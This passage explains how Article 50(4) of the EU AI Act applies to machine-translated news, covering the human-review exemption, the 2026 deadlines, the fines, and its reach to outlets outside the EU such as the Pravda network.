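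Article 50(4) matters most for translated news, because it has no exception for changes that leave the meaning intact. Suppose a newspaper's editors approve an article in English and software then publishes it in ten other languages. The guidelines give a translation that "has undergone human review" as an example of exempt text, which implies that the ten unreviewed versions need a label. The Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and check the facts, so correcting the grammar isn't enough. A translation that a reader makes privately in a browser needs no label, since it isn't published.

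These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output under Article 50(2). Publishers don't have to label articles that appeared before August, but an older translation needs a label if they first publish it after 2 August. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

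The Pravda network would probably have to label its new translations for readers in the EU, because the Commission applies Article 50(4) to organisations outside the Union if they intend people inside it to use the output. But regulators would struggle to collect a fine from a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Even if the network complied, readers would learn from the label only that AI had produced the text, not that the story about President Zelenskyy's telephone call was probably invented.
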